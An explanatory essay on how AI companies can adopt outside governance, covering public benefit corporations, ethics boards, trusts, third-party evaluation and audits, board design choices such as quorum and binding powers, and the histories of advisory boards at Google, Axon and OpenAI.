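# When and how AI companies should adopt ethics boards, external review and other outside governance

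## What is external governance at an AI company, and why would a company want it?

External governance is any standing arrangement by which people outside a company's management advise on, check or decide some of its choices. At AI companies, examples range from a panel of mental-health experts who comment on a chatbot to a trust that appoints most of a company's directors. Companies have mostly adopted these arrangements by choice, and in the United States they are still formally voluntary, although the government has begun to press for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

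### Who decides in an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the executives, and the executives run the business day to day. Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated in the US state of Delaware. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors set long-term strategy, hire and fire executives, and owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts will not second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

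Shareholders own the company but do not run it, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook. They exert influence mainly by voting. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the holders of a majority of shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. Founders have no separate legal standing, but they often hold enough votes to have more influence than anyone else. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

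Outsiders have no say in an AI company's decisions. If a criminal uses the company's model to empty someone's bank account, for example, the victim has no vote at the company and no seat on its board. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider such a person's interests only to the extent that this serves shareholders' financial interests.

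A company can loosen that last rule by becoming a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose the company has named. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have both adopted it.

The duty is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the outsiders who stand to benefit. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock,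 so listing the company would allow many more shareholders to sue. A director who is well informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved the decision.

The first court ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors who sell control of such a company must balance all three interests, not just seek the best price. The court dismissed the shareholders' claims because the directors had met the undemanding test just described. So the form lets willing directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel unwilling ones. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which says that the form permits balancing but does not make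 directors accountable to anyone outside.

### Two kinds of board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Its members may be employees or outsiders, and they may give advice or make binding decisions. People often confuse it with the board of directors, which holds the legal power over the company and can dismiss the chief executive. An ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

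A safety committee can resemble an outside ethics board but be part of the company's own board. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the company's Safety and Security Committee as a committee of directors, which company leaders brief on safety evaluations for major releases. In Delaware, only directors can sit on a board committee, and such a committee can exercise most of the board's powers. A group of outside experts has none of those powers unless the company grants them by contract or in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

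### One risky release under each form

Suppose a company finds in its own tests that its new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Engineers have added safeguards that work most of the time. A rival will launch a similar product next month, and the chief executive wants to release the model. Without any special arrangement, management decides, and the directors can overrule it if they hear of the problem in time.

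**An internal committee** is the baseline for comparison with external governance. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. Its recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them under the *Preparedness Framework*. In the example, the chief executive receives a memo advising delay and may release anyway. Schuett and colleagues point out that insiders get information more easily than outsiders do, but find it harder to take an adversarial role, have less protection from reprisals, and sit on a body that senior management can disband.

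**An advisory council** consists of outsiders whose advice the company is free to ignore. It sees only what the company decides to show it, so it might never hear about the cyberattack tests. If it does, it can warn management in private, and its members can resign or speak out. The company can also dissolve the council.

OpenAI's council on well-being shows how this works in practice. When OpenAI described the council in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it added that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". The council's eight members later warned, reportedly unanimously, against a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversation, but OpenAI kept developing it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026, after employees and investors had also objected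 and its age check had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The council's warning may have influenced the employees and investors, but it did not stop the work by itself.

**An ethics board with binding decisions** decides the matters covered by its charter in place of management. The charter sets out the board's purpose, powers, membership and procedure. In the example, the company would have to submit the release to the board and abide by a vote against it. The board needs to be a separate legal entity because its decisions bind the company through a contract between the two. The board cannot physically stop a launch, and the worst legal consequence for a company that defies it is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override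 a decision.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. Those powers cover decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but not model releases. Meta pays for the board through a trust, several years in advance, so the company cannot easily pressure it by threatening to cut its funding.

**An outside trust or nonprofit** can appoint some or all of a company's directors. Delaware law lets a company create a special class of shares whose holders elect some of the directors, and only those holders can vote to remove those directors without cause. They can therefore shape the board without owning much of the company. A trust at Anthropic has the power to choose four of seven directors this way, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, as Stokel-Walker describes.

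The trustees in the example would have picked directors who might step in, and could replace them afterwards, but would never vote on the release themselves. Management cannot ignore a board that can dismiss it, but the board has to learn of the question first. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such decisions. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release directly, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Such arrangements are designed to be hard to abolish. Abolishing Anthropic's would take substantial agreement among several parties.

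External review, which consists of evaluation and audit, informs the people who make decisions, and sometimes everyone else, without transferring any power to decide. It therefore doesn't belong on the same scale as forms of governance that do transfer that power.

**Third-party evaluation** means that an organisation other than the developer tests a model. Testers might, for example, try to get the model to help with a cyberattack and report how often its safeguards fail. The company can fix the fault, release the model anyway, or decline to invite the testers back. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers addressed before release. They also note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public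 information.

**An audit** checks whether a company's claims and practices meet stated criteria. If the company in the example had promised never to release a model with dangerous cyber skills unless its safeguards passed a certain test, the auditor would check whether it kept the promise. The auditor would need internal records and staff interviews as well as access to the model. The auditor's report gives conclusions and, in the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, one of four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Management can disregard the findings unless a law, a contract or the directors require it to act on them, and a company that hired its auditor voluntarily can hire a different one the next year. Stan noted that the December 2026 pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

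### Why a company might want it

Outsiders can notice things that a company's own team misses, because people who have spent a year on a model share assumptions about it. Brundage and colleagues treat groupthink as a constant risk of self-assessment. An auditor who works with several developers can also carry lessons from one to another. The companies partly accept this reasoning. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote that outside assessments can add methodological independence and supplement expertise, though they "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work.

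Commercial pressure is a separate problem that better information does not solve. The people who judge whether a model is safe work for a firm that loses money while they deliberate. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A company that foresees this pressure can use external governance as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise hard or impossible to break later. Some forms bind the company much more strongly than others. A company that ignores an advisory council suffers some embarrassment, but directors appointed by a trust may be able to fire a chief executive who ignores them.

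External governance can also help a company earn trust. A hospital or government agency cannot inspect a frontier model itself, but it can rely on a credible audit. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, so the careful developer has a self-interested reason to want outside checks. But a company that mainly wants to look trustworthy can appoint eminent advisers for their reputations without changing any of its decisions, a practice known as performative governance or ethics washing.

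Staff and investors also make demands. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes OpenAI's retreat from "adult mode" to worries among investors and internal teams, and a company might prefer to hear such worries early, through a regular channel. But the same groups can also oppose a board's decisions. When OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and investor pressure brought him back within days.

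Companies also hope to get ahead of regulation. The law firm CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018) listed preparation for future rules among the benefits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the United States kept to self-regulation after the White House accord of September 2026, in which the companies first promised independent audits. It is hard to know whether those promises held off legislation. A company that fears legislation has reason to sign either way, and early voluntary norms tend to shape what later law can realistically demand.

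### Why a company might refuse

The most obvious drawback is delay. CMS warned that approval steps lengthen the time to market, which does more harm in a fast-moving field. The delay also affects companies unevenly, since a cautious company waits while its rival releases products. Brundage and colleagues concede that selective participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. They propose wide participation, which no single company can bring about.

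Companies also worry about leaks, because reviewers may see trade secrets or unpatched weaknesses. This objection is fairly weak against auditors. Companies already let financial auditors examine their accounts and penetration testers (people hired to break in) test their networks, and an AI auditor can read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The objection is stronger against a council whose whole value comes from speaking publicly.

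The objection about losing control is harder to answer, because giving up control is what makes the commitment credible. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board for this reason. Investors may object too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status alone could lead some of them to discount the stock. A company can limit how much control it gives up by handing over only a narrow class of decisions, such as releases above a set level of risk.

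The objection in principle is that the outsiders answer to nobody. Shareholders can vote out directors, but it is often unclear who could remove a bad trustee. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Schuett and colleagues don't resolve the problem, but raise the possibility of a central body to oversee the ethics boards of many companies. CMS suggested published annual reports, while admitting that these would reveal confidential information. Ordinary corporate governance can have a similar weakness, because a founder with a majority of the votes answers to few people.

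Both CMS and Schuett et al. also warn that other teams may do less once an ethics board exists, because they assume the board will catch whatever they miss. This worry gets less attention than it deserves. Part-time outsiders are badly placed to catch other teams' mistakes. For example, the ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year.

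## How should an ethics board be designed?

Part-time outsiders are more likely to catch a serious mistake if the company gives them a clear job, good information and rules that let them reach a decision. Schuett and colleagues divide ethics board design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They ask how each option affects the board's ability to reduce risks to society, especially threats to many people's lives. They do not recommend a single design, because most of the choices depend on the company's circumstances.

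*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler, Basl and Tiell, 2019), an earlier guide from Northeastern University and the consulting firm Accenture, covers many of the same topics for any organisation that uses data or AI. No AI ethics committee had a record of working well at the time, so the guide draws on hospital ethics committees and on institutional review boards, which must approve nearly all research on human subjects in the United States. Schuett and colleagues criticise the guide for covering only a handful of choices, without much detail. But it is better than their paper on everyday matters, such as which projects a committee should see and what a project team should submit.

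Neither work measures whether companies with one design cause less harm than companies with another. Both rely on analogies and a few well-known cases, so they are more useful as lists of questions to settle than as proven answers.

### What the board should do

Schuett and colleagues describe six jobs a charter could give the board. Suppose again that a company wants to release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

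An ethics board that advises the directors affects the release least directly. It might have warned them a year earlier against an investor who wanted faster launches, or urged them to spend more on safety research. Its advice reduces risk only if the directors understand it, can act on it and care about more than profit. It also helps if the ethics board can speak to them directly.

A board that oversees releases acts while the company can still prevent harm. It might allow release only through an online interface, so that the company can check who its customers are and cut off any who misuse the model. Or it might ask the company to release a weaker version first and watch how people use it. The board could also take part in the risk assessment before the release decision. Members could point out dangers the engineers overlooked, try to get past the safeguards, or hire an outside team to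 try.

Another job is to review how the company manages risk in general, for example whether it follows its own safety policy. An internal audit department normally does this work, so an ethics board adds a lot only where the company has no such department. The review also takes a lot of time, and most ethics board members lack the expertise for it. An easier job is to interpret the company's ethics principles. For instance, a board might rule that releasing a model criminals can easily misuse violates Google's principle "be socially beneficial". Such a ruling will matter little if the company adopted its principles for publicity.

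The board could also receive complaints from staff. If an engineer finds a severe flaw and their manager threatens to fire them for mentioning it, they might trust an independent board more than anyone in management. Telling the board is also safer than telling the press if news of the flaw would help an attacker. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising, but warn that a board could easily make things worse. At least one member needs relevant experience, and staff have to know they can go to the board.

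No board that meets a few times a year can do all six jobs well, so the charter also has to limit which projects the board reviews. Sandler and colleagues suggest setting that limit by sector, type of technology or type of activity. A bank might send its board every system that decides who gets a loan, and exempt one that forecasts how much paper its branches will use. For projects within the board's remit that look harmless, Sandler and colleagues propose a faster route, in which a single member either confirms that the project needs no full review or refers it to the whole board.

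The weak point in Sandler and colleagues' process is that the project team makes the initial assessment and chooses the review route, and a team with a launch date has a reason to call its project routine. The single reviewer can catch this only if the team describes the project candidly, so Sandler and colleagues want written rules on what a submission must contain.

A committee also needs a standard to judge by. One standard Sandler and colleagues offer is whether an impartial citizen would agree that the organisation had properly considered the ethics of the project. A company could meet this standard and still release something dangerous, because it tests how diligently the company considered the ethics. A board that exists to reduce risk therefore also needs a threshold for acceptable harm, though Schuett and colleagues admit that setting one is extremely difficult.

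### Inside the company or outside it

An external board can be a nonprofit or a company, and its members don't depend on the AI developer for their careers. It can also serve several companies, which spreads the cost and lets members learn from more cases. TechTarget described a shared board at Northeastern University, whose members review products for organisations that apply. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, welcomed the board because mostly large organisations have their own, but said it would be effective only if it could change how companies design their products. That would be hard, because companies use the board voluntarily and can stop using it.

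Management can disband a committee of insiders at will, but outsiders need longer to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues suggest liaisons as a partial remedy. Some board members could sit in on research meetings or meetings of the directors, and employees could attend the board's sessions. Microsoft, for example, regularly invites engineers to the working groups of its internal ethics committee. Liaisons who spend every week with a research team may come to share its assumptions, so a board would do well to rotate them.

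Large boards can also split into subcommittees, such as one that handles only model releases. This speeds up decisions because fewer people take part in each decision, but it adds complexity that a small board does not need.

### SAP's outside panel and inside committee

SAP, a German maker of business software, has both an external and an internal body. In September 2018, it announced an external panel of experts from academia, politics and industry, who would work with a steering committee of its own executives (SAP, 2018).

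At SAP, insiders have the power to hold up a project. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) requires developers to drop any project that crosses one of SAP's red lines, such as surveillance that abuses people's rights. A high-risk project, such as one that processes personal data or makes automated decisions, cannot proceed until the steering committee has assessed it.

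The outside panel discusses AI ethics with the committee twice a year, according to SAP (2023). Five experts took part in the 2023 meeting. A member of SAP's Executive Board sponsors the panel, and its detailed findings go to both the committee and the Executive Board. According to SAP's training material, the committee and the panel both review high-risk cases. But SAP treated every generative AI project as high-risk in 2023, and a panel of five that meets twice a year is unlikely to have reviewed more than a sample.

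The public evidence of the panel's influence is modest. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher on the panel, said in an interview with SAP that the company pauses projects over ethical concerns. But her example of the panel's own effect was an online course and a series of talks, which SAP introduced after the panel asked how it could talk to teams about projects that might have to stop. She also said, as praise, that the SAP team "doesn't actually need the panel". That may be true of the people she met, but it leaves open what the panel would do if SAP and its advisers seriously disagreed.

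The committee has a different weakness. SAP's *Responsible AI* lists eleven senior leaders as its members. They include the chief risk officer and the data protection officer, but also the chief revenue officer for the company's AI business, who has an interest in selling the products under review. It is also unclear how much power the committee has. The May 2026 edition of the handbook, by Lombana Diaz and Welsch, requires an impact assessment at the start of every AI project and further review of high-risk projects. But SAP has described the committee as recommending further action, so its conclusions may not be binding.

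*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite division of labour. It covers internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of the AI systems it builds. A team of employees would investigate each system and write a report, and a separate, independent board would make the final decision and could consult outside experts when unsure. This suits a developer that makes a few very consequential decisions a year, each worth days of the board's time. It would not suit SAP, which adds AI to too many ordinary business products for an outside board to decide on each one.

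Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, suggest figures that would help outsiders check an arrangement like SAP's. One is the share of high-risk projects that went through ethics review before launch, with a target of 100%. Another is the share of reported breaches that the organisation corrected. They have not tried the scheme in practice, and a company could meet the review target with shallow reviews. Still, outsiders would learn much more from these two figures than from a company's published principles alone.

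### Who sits on the board

According to the business school IMD, a company ethics board is usually an advisory body made up mostly of outsiders whom the company appoints. A company that picks every member can shape the board's views without changing its charter.

Schuett and colleagues consider the initial appointments most important, because a bad choice can threaten the whole board, as it did at Google. They suggest that a special formation committee with enough time and expertise will often choose better than the directors would. After that, the board can appoint its own new members, which stops the company from gradually changing the board's direction. But such a board may become a closed group of like-minded people. Letting the public and the company nominate candidates for the board to choose from reduces that risk without returning control to management.

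The rules for removing board members should be stricter than the rules for appointing them. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would forbid removing members for the substance of their decisions. Fixed terms also protect members, but only until the term ends. If the company controls renewal, members who want another term have a reason to please it, so a single long term may be safer than several short ones.

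Sandler and colleagues recommend protecting employees who sit on an internal committee by banning retaliation or by reporting decisions without revealing how each member voted. They also note that committees overseeing animal and stem-cell research often include at least one person from outside the institution.

The boards that Schuett and colleagues list have 7 to 22 members. A larger board can hear more cases and include more kinds of people, but it is harder to find enough qualified members and to reach agreement. On a small board, one member with a conflict of interest has far more influence. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a board with more cases needs more members.

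Sandler and colleagues list five kinds of member: technical, ethical and legal experts, people who know the field in which the system will operate, and citizens who speak for the public. One person can fill more than one role. For the cyberattack model, the board might want a security researcher who has tested real networks and someone who runs computer systems that criminals could attack, such as a hospital's. Schuett and colleagues add that directors take senior people more seriously, which matters most when the board can only advise, but that junior people often do the work.

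Time is probably the tightest constraint on an ethics board. Schuett and colleagues found no external board that required full-time work, and some require only an hour or two a week. At two hours a week, a member works about 100 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks. That may be enough to discuss principles, but not to examine the evidence behind each major release.

Pay has to match the workload. Axon's board members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. A company that pays nothing for demanding work will struggle to find qualified people. But a member who relies on a large salary has a financial reason to avoid displeasing the company, so the charter should fix pay for the whole term so that management can't cut it.

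### Money, information and the right to publish

Ethics boards' budgets range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars, and the money usually has to come from the company or from philanthropists. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding to direct payments from the company, and give Meta's trust as an example. Much of the money should go on staff. At Axon, an outside organisation called the Policing Project did research for the board, ran its meetings and drafted its reports.

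When management briefs an external board, it may leave out an awkward test result, send it late or bury it in a 300-page document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards gather some information themselves, through formal requests for documents and informal talks with employees. These sources have their own biases, since a whistleblower's account may be too negative just as a manager's may be too positive. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to provide the most objective information.

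A right to request documents is weak if the company can refuse without explanation. A better charter would list what the board automatically receives before each major release, including the full safety test results, and require the company to give written reasons for withholding anything else. The board may also want its own law firm, auditor or academic testers. Schuett and colleagues doubt that this is always worth the cost, because the company may already have hired the same kind of expert. But the board could ask its expert whether the agreed safety test was the right one, where the company might ask whether its safeguards pass it.

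A board without binding powers exerts pressure mainly through what it publishes. Axon's board published annual reports, and Google's short-lived council planned to publish summaries of its discussions. Sandler and colleagues note that openness about a committee's findings builds trust, but that members need enough confidentiality to speak freely. They leave each organisation to decide whether to allow dissenting reports.

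A charter can largely meet both needs. It could let the board publish its decisions and any dissent, keep the discussion itself private, and give the company a short fixed period, say 30 days, to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the company can delay publication indefinitely or remove whatever embarrasses it, the board has no real right to publish.

### How vacancies can disable a board

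Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all ethics boards to decide by voting. They warn that even rules that look like formalities can change what a board can do. For example, a board with nine seats might be deciding whether to block the cyberattack model, with a quorum of five, meaning that at least five members must attend for a vote to count.

If only five members of a nine-seat board attend a vote on whether to block a model, and the charter requires a majority of those present, three votes are enough. A third of the board can then decide for everyone. If the charter requires a majority of all seats, the five must be unanimous. If it requires two-thirds of all seats, blocking the model takes six votes, so the five can discuss it but cannot block it.

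The gap between these rules widens as seats fall vacant.

| Vacant seats | Members left | Majority of those present, if five attend | Majority of all nine seats | Two-thirds of all nine seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Impossible |
| 5 | 4 | No quorum | No quorum | No quorum |

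A two-thirds decision needs six votes on the nine-seat board, even when seats are vacant. Four opponents can therefore block a decision on a full board, but two are enough when two seats are vacant. Opponents can also prevent a vote by staying away, because the quorum is five members. This takes five absences on a full board, but only three when two seats are vacant. If five seats are vacant, the remaining four members cannot hold a valid vote even if they all agree.

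A company that controls appointments can disable its board without abolishing it or dismissing anyone, by letting terms expire and leaving the seats empty. Meanwhile, it can keep listing the remaining members on its website. Seats might also stay empty by accident, since qualified people are scarce and searches take time.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority requirement could bias a board towards inaction. The effect on safety depends on what happens when the board cannot decide. If the company needs the board's approval to release a model, a board with too few members to decide holds up every release, so management has a strong reason to fill the seats. If the board can only veto releases, the company can go ahead with all of them while the board is unable to act.

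One remedy is to set the quorum by the number of members in office instead of the number of seats. The board could then keep working, but with four members left, the quorum would fall to three, and two votes could block a release. Few companies would want two people to have that power. Preventing vacancies seems better. The charter can stagger the members' terms, keep members in office until their successors arrive, and let the remaining members fill any seat the company has left empty for, say, 60 days.

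The charter should also say how abstentions count. If five members attend and two abstain because they have shares in a rival, the other three must all agree when a decision requires a majority of those present, but two are enough when it requires only a majority of votes cast. Proxy votes, which let an absent member ask someone else to vote for them, could prevent some deadlocks, though the absent member will not have heard the discussion.

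The board must also be able to call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that meets only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. Long notice periods can cause the same problem. Meta's Oversight Board gives eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, but only two days' notice of remote ones. A company whose rival launches next month would release its model before the eight weeks were up.

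### Should the board's decisions bind the company?

Schuett and colleagues think a board with binding powers would probably reduce risk more than an advisory one. That is likely if the two boards are otherwise identical, but they rarely will be. A company that agrees to obey a board will try to limit what the board can decide. An advisory board might discuss research plans, investors and military contracts, while a binding one rules on a single type of decision. Managers may also share less with people who can stop their project, and a binding decision based on poor information can be worse than good advice.

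Boards also make mistakes. A model that helps attackers might also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses, so a board that blocked it could leave hospitals less safe. If the board's decisions are binding, management has to follow even the bad ones, whereas it could ignore bad advice. Sandler and colleagues would give a board the power to stop a project only when the work is sensitive and has wide effects. They regard that power as too burdensome and inefficient for other work.

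The more power a board has, the more its own work needs checking. Sandler and colleagues suggest that outsiders could observe its meetings, evaluate its past decisions or submit test cases. For example, an evaluator could give the board the facts of an old release, with the names changed, and see whether it notices a danger that later proved real. Somebody still has to act on a poor result, and if the company can dismiss a board that scores badly, it can take back the control it gave away. Publishing the evaluation and allowing removal only for persistent failure to do the job would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

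The law limits how much of their authority directors can hand over. Delaware's corporation law puts directors in charge of a company's business, except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors can take advice, and can agree by contract to follow an outside body on some matters, but a contract that handed over most of their judgement would be much easier to challenge. Courts are also more willing to enforce rights that come from the certificate or from a special class of shares than to make a company carry out a contract. Directors normally need a shareholder vote to change the certificate.

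The usual compromise is to let the company's directors override the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues describe a contract under which the directors can reverse a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. If six of nine ethics board members, or two-thirds, vote to block a model, a company with seven directors would need five of them to release it. If only five of the nine vote to block, a simple majority of four directors would be enough. The rule therefore protects the ethics board well only when its members largely agree. It would protect the ethics board better if the directors also had to publish their reasons.

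*AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges that an outside board's value depends on who can disband or overrule it. The charter should therefore make abolishing the board or changing its powers at least as hard as overriding one of its decisions. Otherwise, even if the board has the final say, a company that loses a vote can change the rules and try again.

Few companies have accepted anything close to an outside veto, and many do not even give their own directors a clear part in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, and nine scored 10% or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board of directors. The chief executive usually kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%. OpenAI's policy lets the directors reverse management's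 decisions, and Naver's gives the directors or their risk committee the final decision. The grades reflect what the companies wrote, not how their directors behaved.

A board without binding powers can still make its advice hard to ignore. Its members can publish their objections or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can press the directors to respond. Schuett and colleagues think the threat from employees could be serious for a company that is short of talent. These pressures work only if people outside the board learn what it advised. A company that refuses to give its board a veto could still give it a firm right to publish its advice, which would take much less control away from management.

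## What happened to the advisory boards at Google, Axon, DeepMind and OpenAI?

Outside advisers at Google, Axon, DeepMind and OpenAI had no veto, so they relied on persuasion, publicity and the threat of resignation. Axon followed its board's advice to keep face recognition off police body cameras, while Google closed its council before it met.

### Google's external advisory council

In 2018, a staff revolt forced Google to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract. Google then adopted AI principles, and in March 2019 it announced an outside council to help apply them, as Bergen reported in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (2019). The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members, including a philosopher, a mathematician, a privacy researcher and a former US deputy secretary of state. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance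 the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would consider some of the company's hardest problems, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings that year.

The council could only advise. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) point out in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* that it was unclear which projects the members would monitor, whom they would report to or which executives would act on their advice. Google also expected them to work without pay.

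Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A group of employees called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal in an open letter reported by Fortune (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed their petition, according to Common Dreams (2019). The other was Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Her appointment revived the dispute over military work, according to a Vox article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

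The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported that Google shut the council down on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met. The council therefore changed nothing about Google's products. In its closing note, Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

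The dispute over the council's members explains its sudden closure better than its design does. Candelon and colleagues blame the design, and say that Google never set the council up to succeed. Four unpaid meetings a year with no clear remit would probably have made it ineffective, but it closed before its first meeting. The vague remit may have made the dispute worse, since employees had little to judge the council by except its members.

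There was a reasonable case for appointing a conservative, because Google's products affect people of every political view, and advisers who share its staff's outlook could miss objections that much of the public would raise. Candelon and colleagues themselves want review boards to include some people with unconventional views. But the protesters objected specifically to James's public statements about trans people and immigrants, which they thought disqualified her from advising on fairness to those groups.

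A slower search that consulted staff might have found a conservative whom most employees could accept. Google's announcement also included no procedure for handling a challenge to a member. Once the petition had spread, the company could keep James and face more protests, remove her because of her views, or abandon the council. Abandoning it caused Google some embarrassment but disrupted no work, because no decision depended on the council.

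### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. It formed its ethics board in 2018 to advise on the AI products it was developing. Police forces decide what to buy, but the people officers film or stun have no say. A board of experts in policing, privacy and technology could tell the company about harms its customers might not mention.

The board was purely advisory, and Axon sometimes rejected its advice, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). But members saw products the company was considering as well as those it already sold, and they could inform the public and lawmakers about them. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that its operating principles also required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan as serious as an armed drone. The board officially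 met twice a year, and each member earned about $15,000.

In 2019, Axon's board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify its use. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. According to the members' statement, the company also withdrew a software tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation to control licence-plate readers, and created a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The coalition came from the board's insistence that Axon treat the community, not the police, as its ultimate customer.

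Members of Axon's ethics board had a motive to believe they were influential, and Axon might have held back face recognition anyway to avoid a scandal over a wrongful arrest. Still, the company accepted the board's recommendation publicly, which made it harder to reverse the decision quietly. None of the other three boards has as clear a record of keeping a feature out of a product.

The board's last dispute with Axon began in spring 2022, when the company proposed a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, for use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. It also specified the controls it would expect if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

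Then a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, on 2 June, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surround those places with cameras that streamed live video, and use AI surveillance to activate the drones. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. On 6 June, nine of them resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

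Fortune (2022) and The Markup put the board's membership at 12, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) puts it at 13. The 8–4 vote accounts for 12 people, though a thirteenth could have abstained or missed the meeting. If there were 12, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the small trial.

Opposition to armed drones therefore probably doesn't explain every resignation. The nine who resigned wrote in their statement that they had always known Axon could reject their advice. They objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and that it had embraced live, persistent surveillance after years of warnings from the board.

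Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, believed that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The best argument for his approach is that announcing an idea early gives people time to object before the company builds anything. People did object, and Axon paused the project within days. But the board was already writing a report that would have opened the same debate and included the objections. Even a two-week consultation would have done Axon little harm, since the product did not exist.

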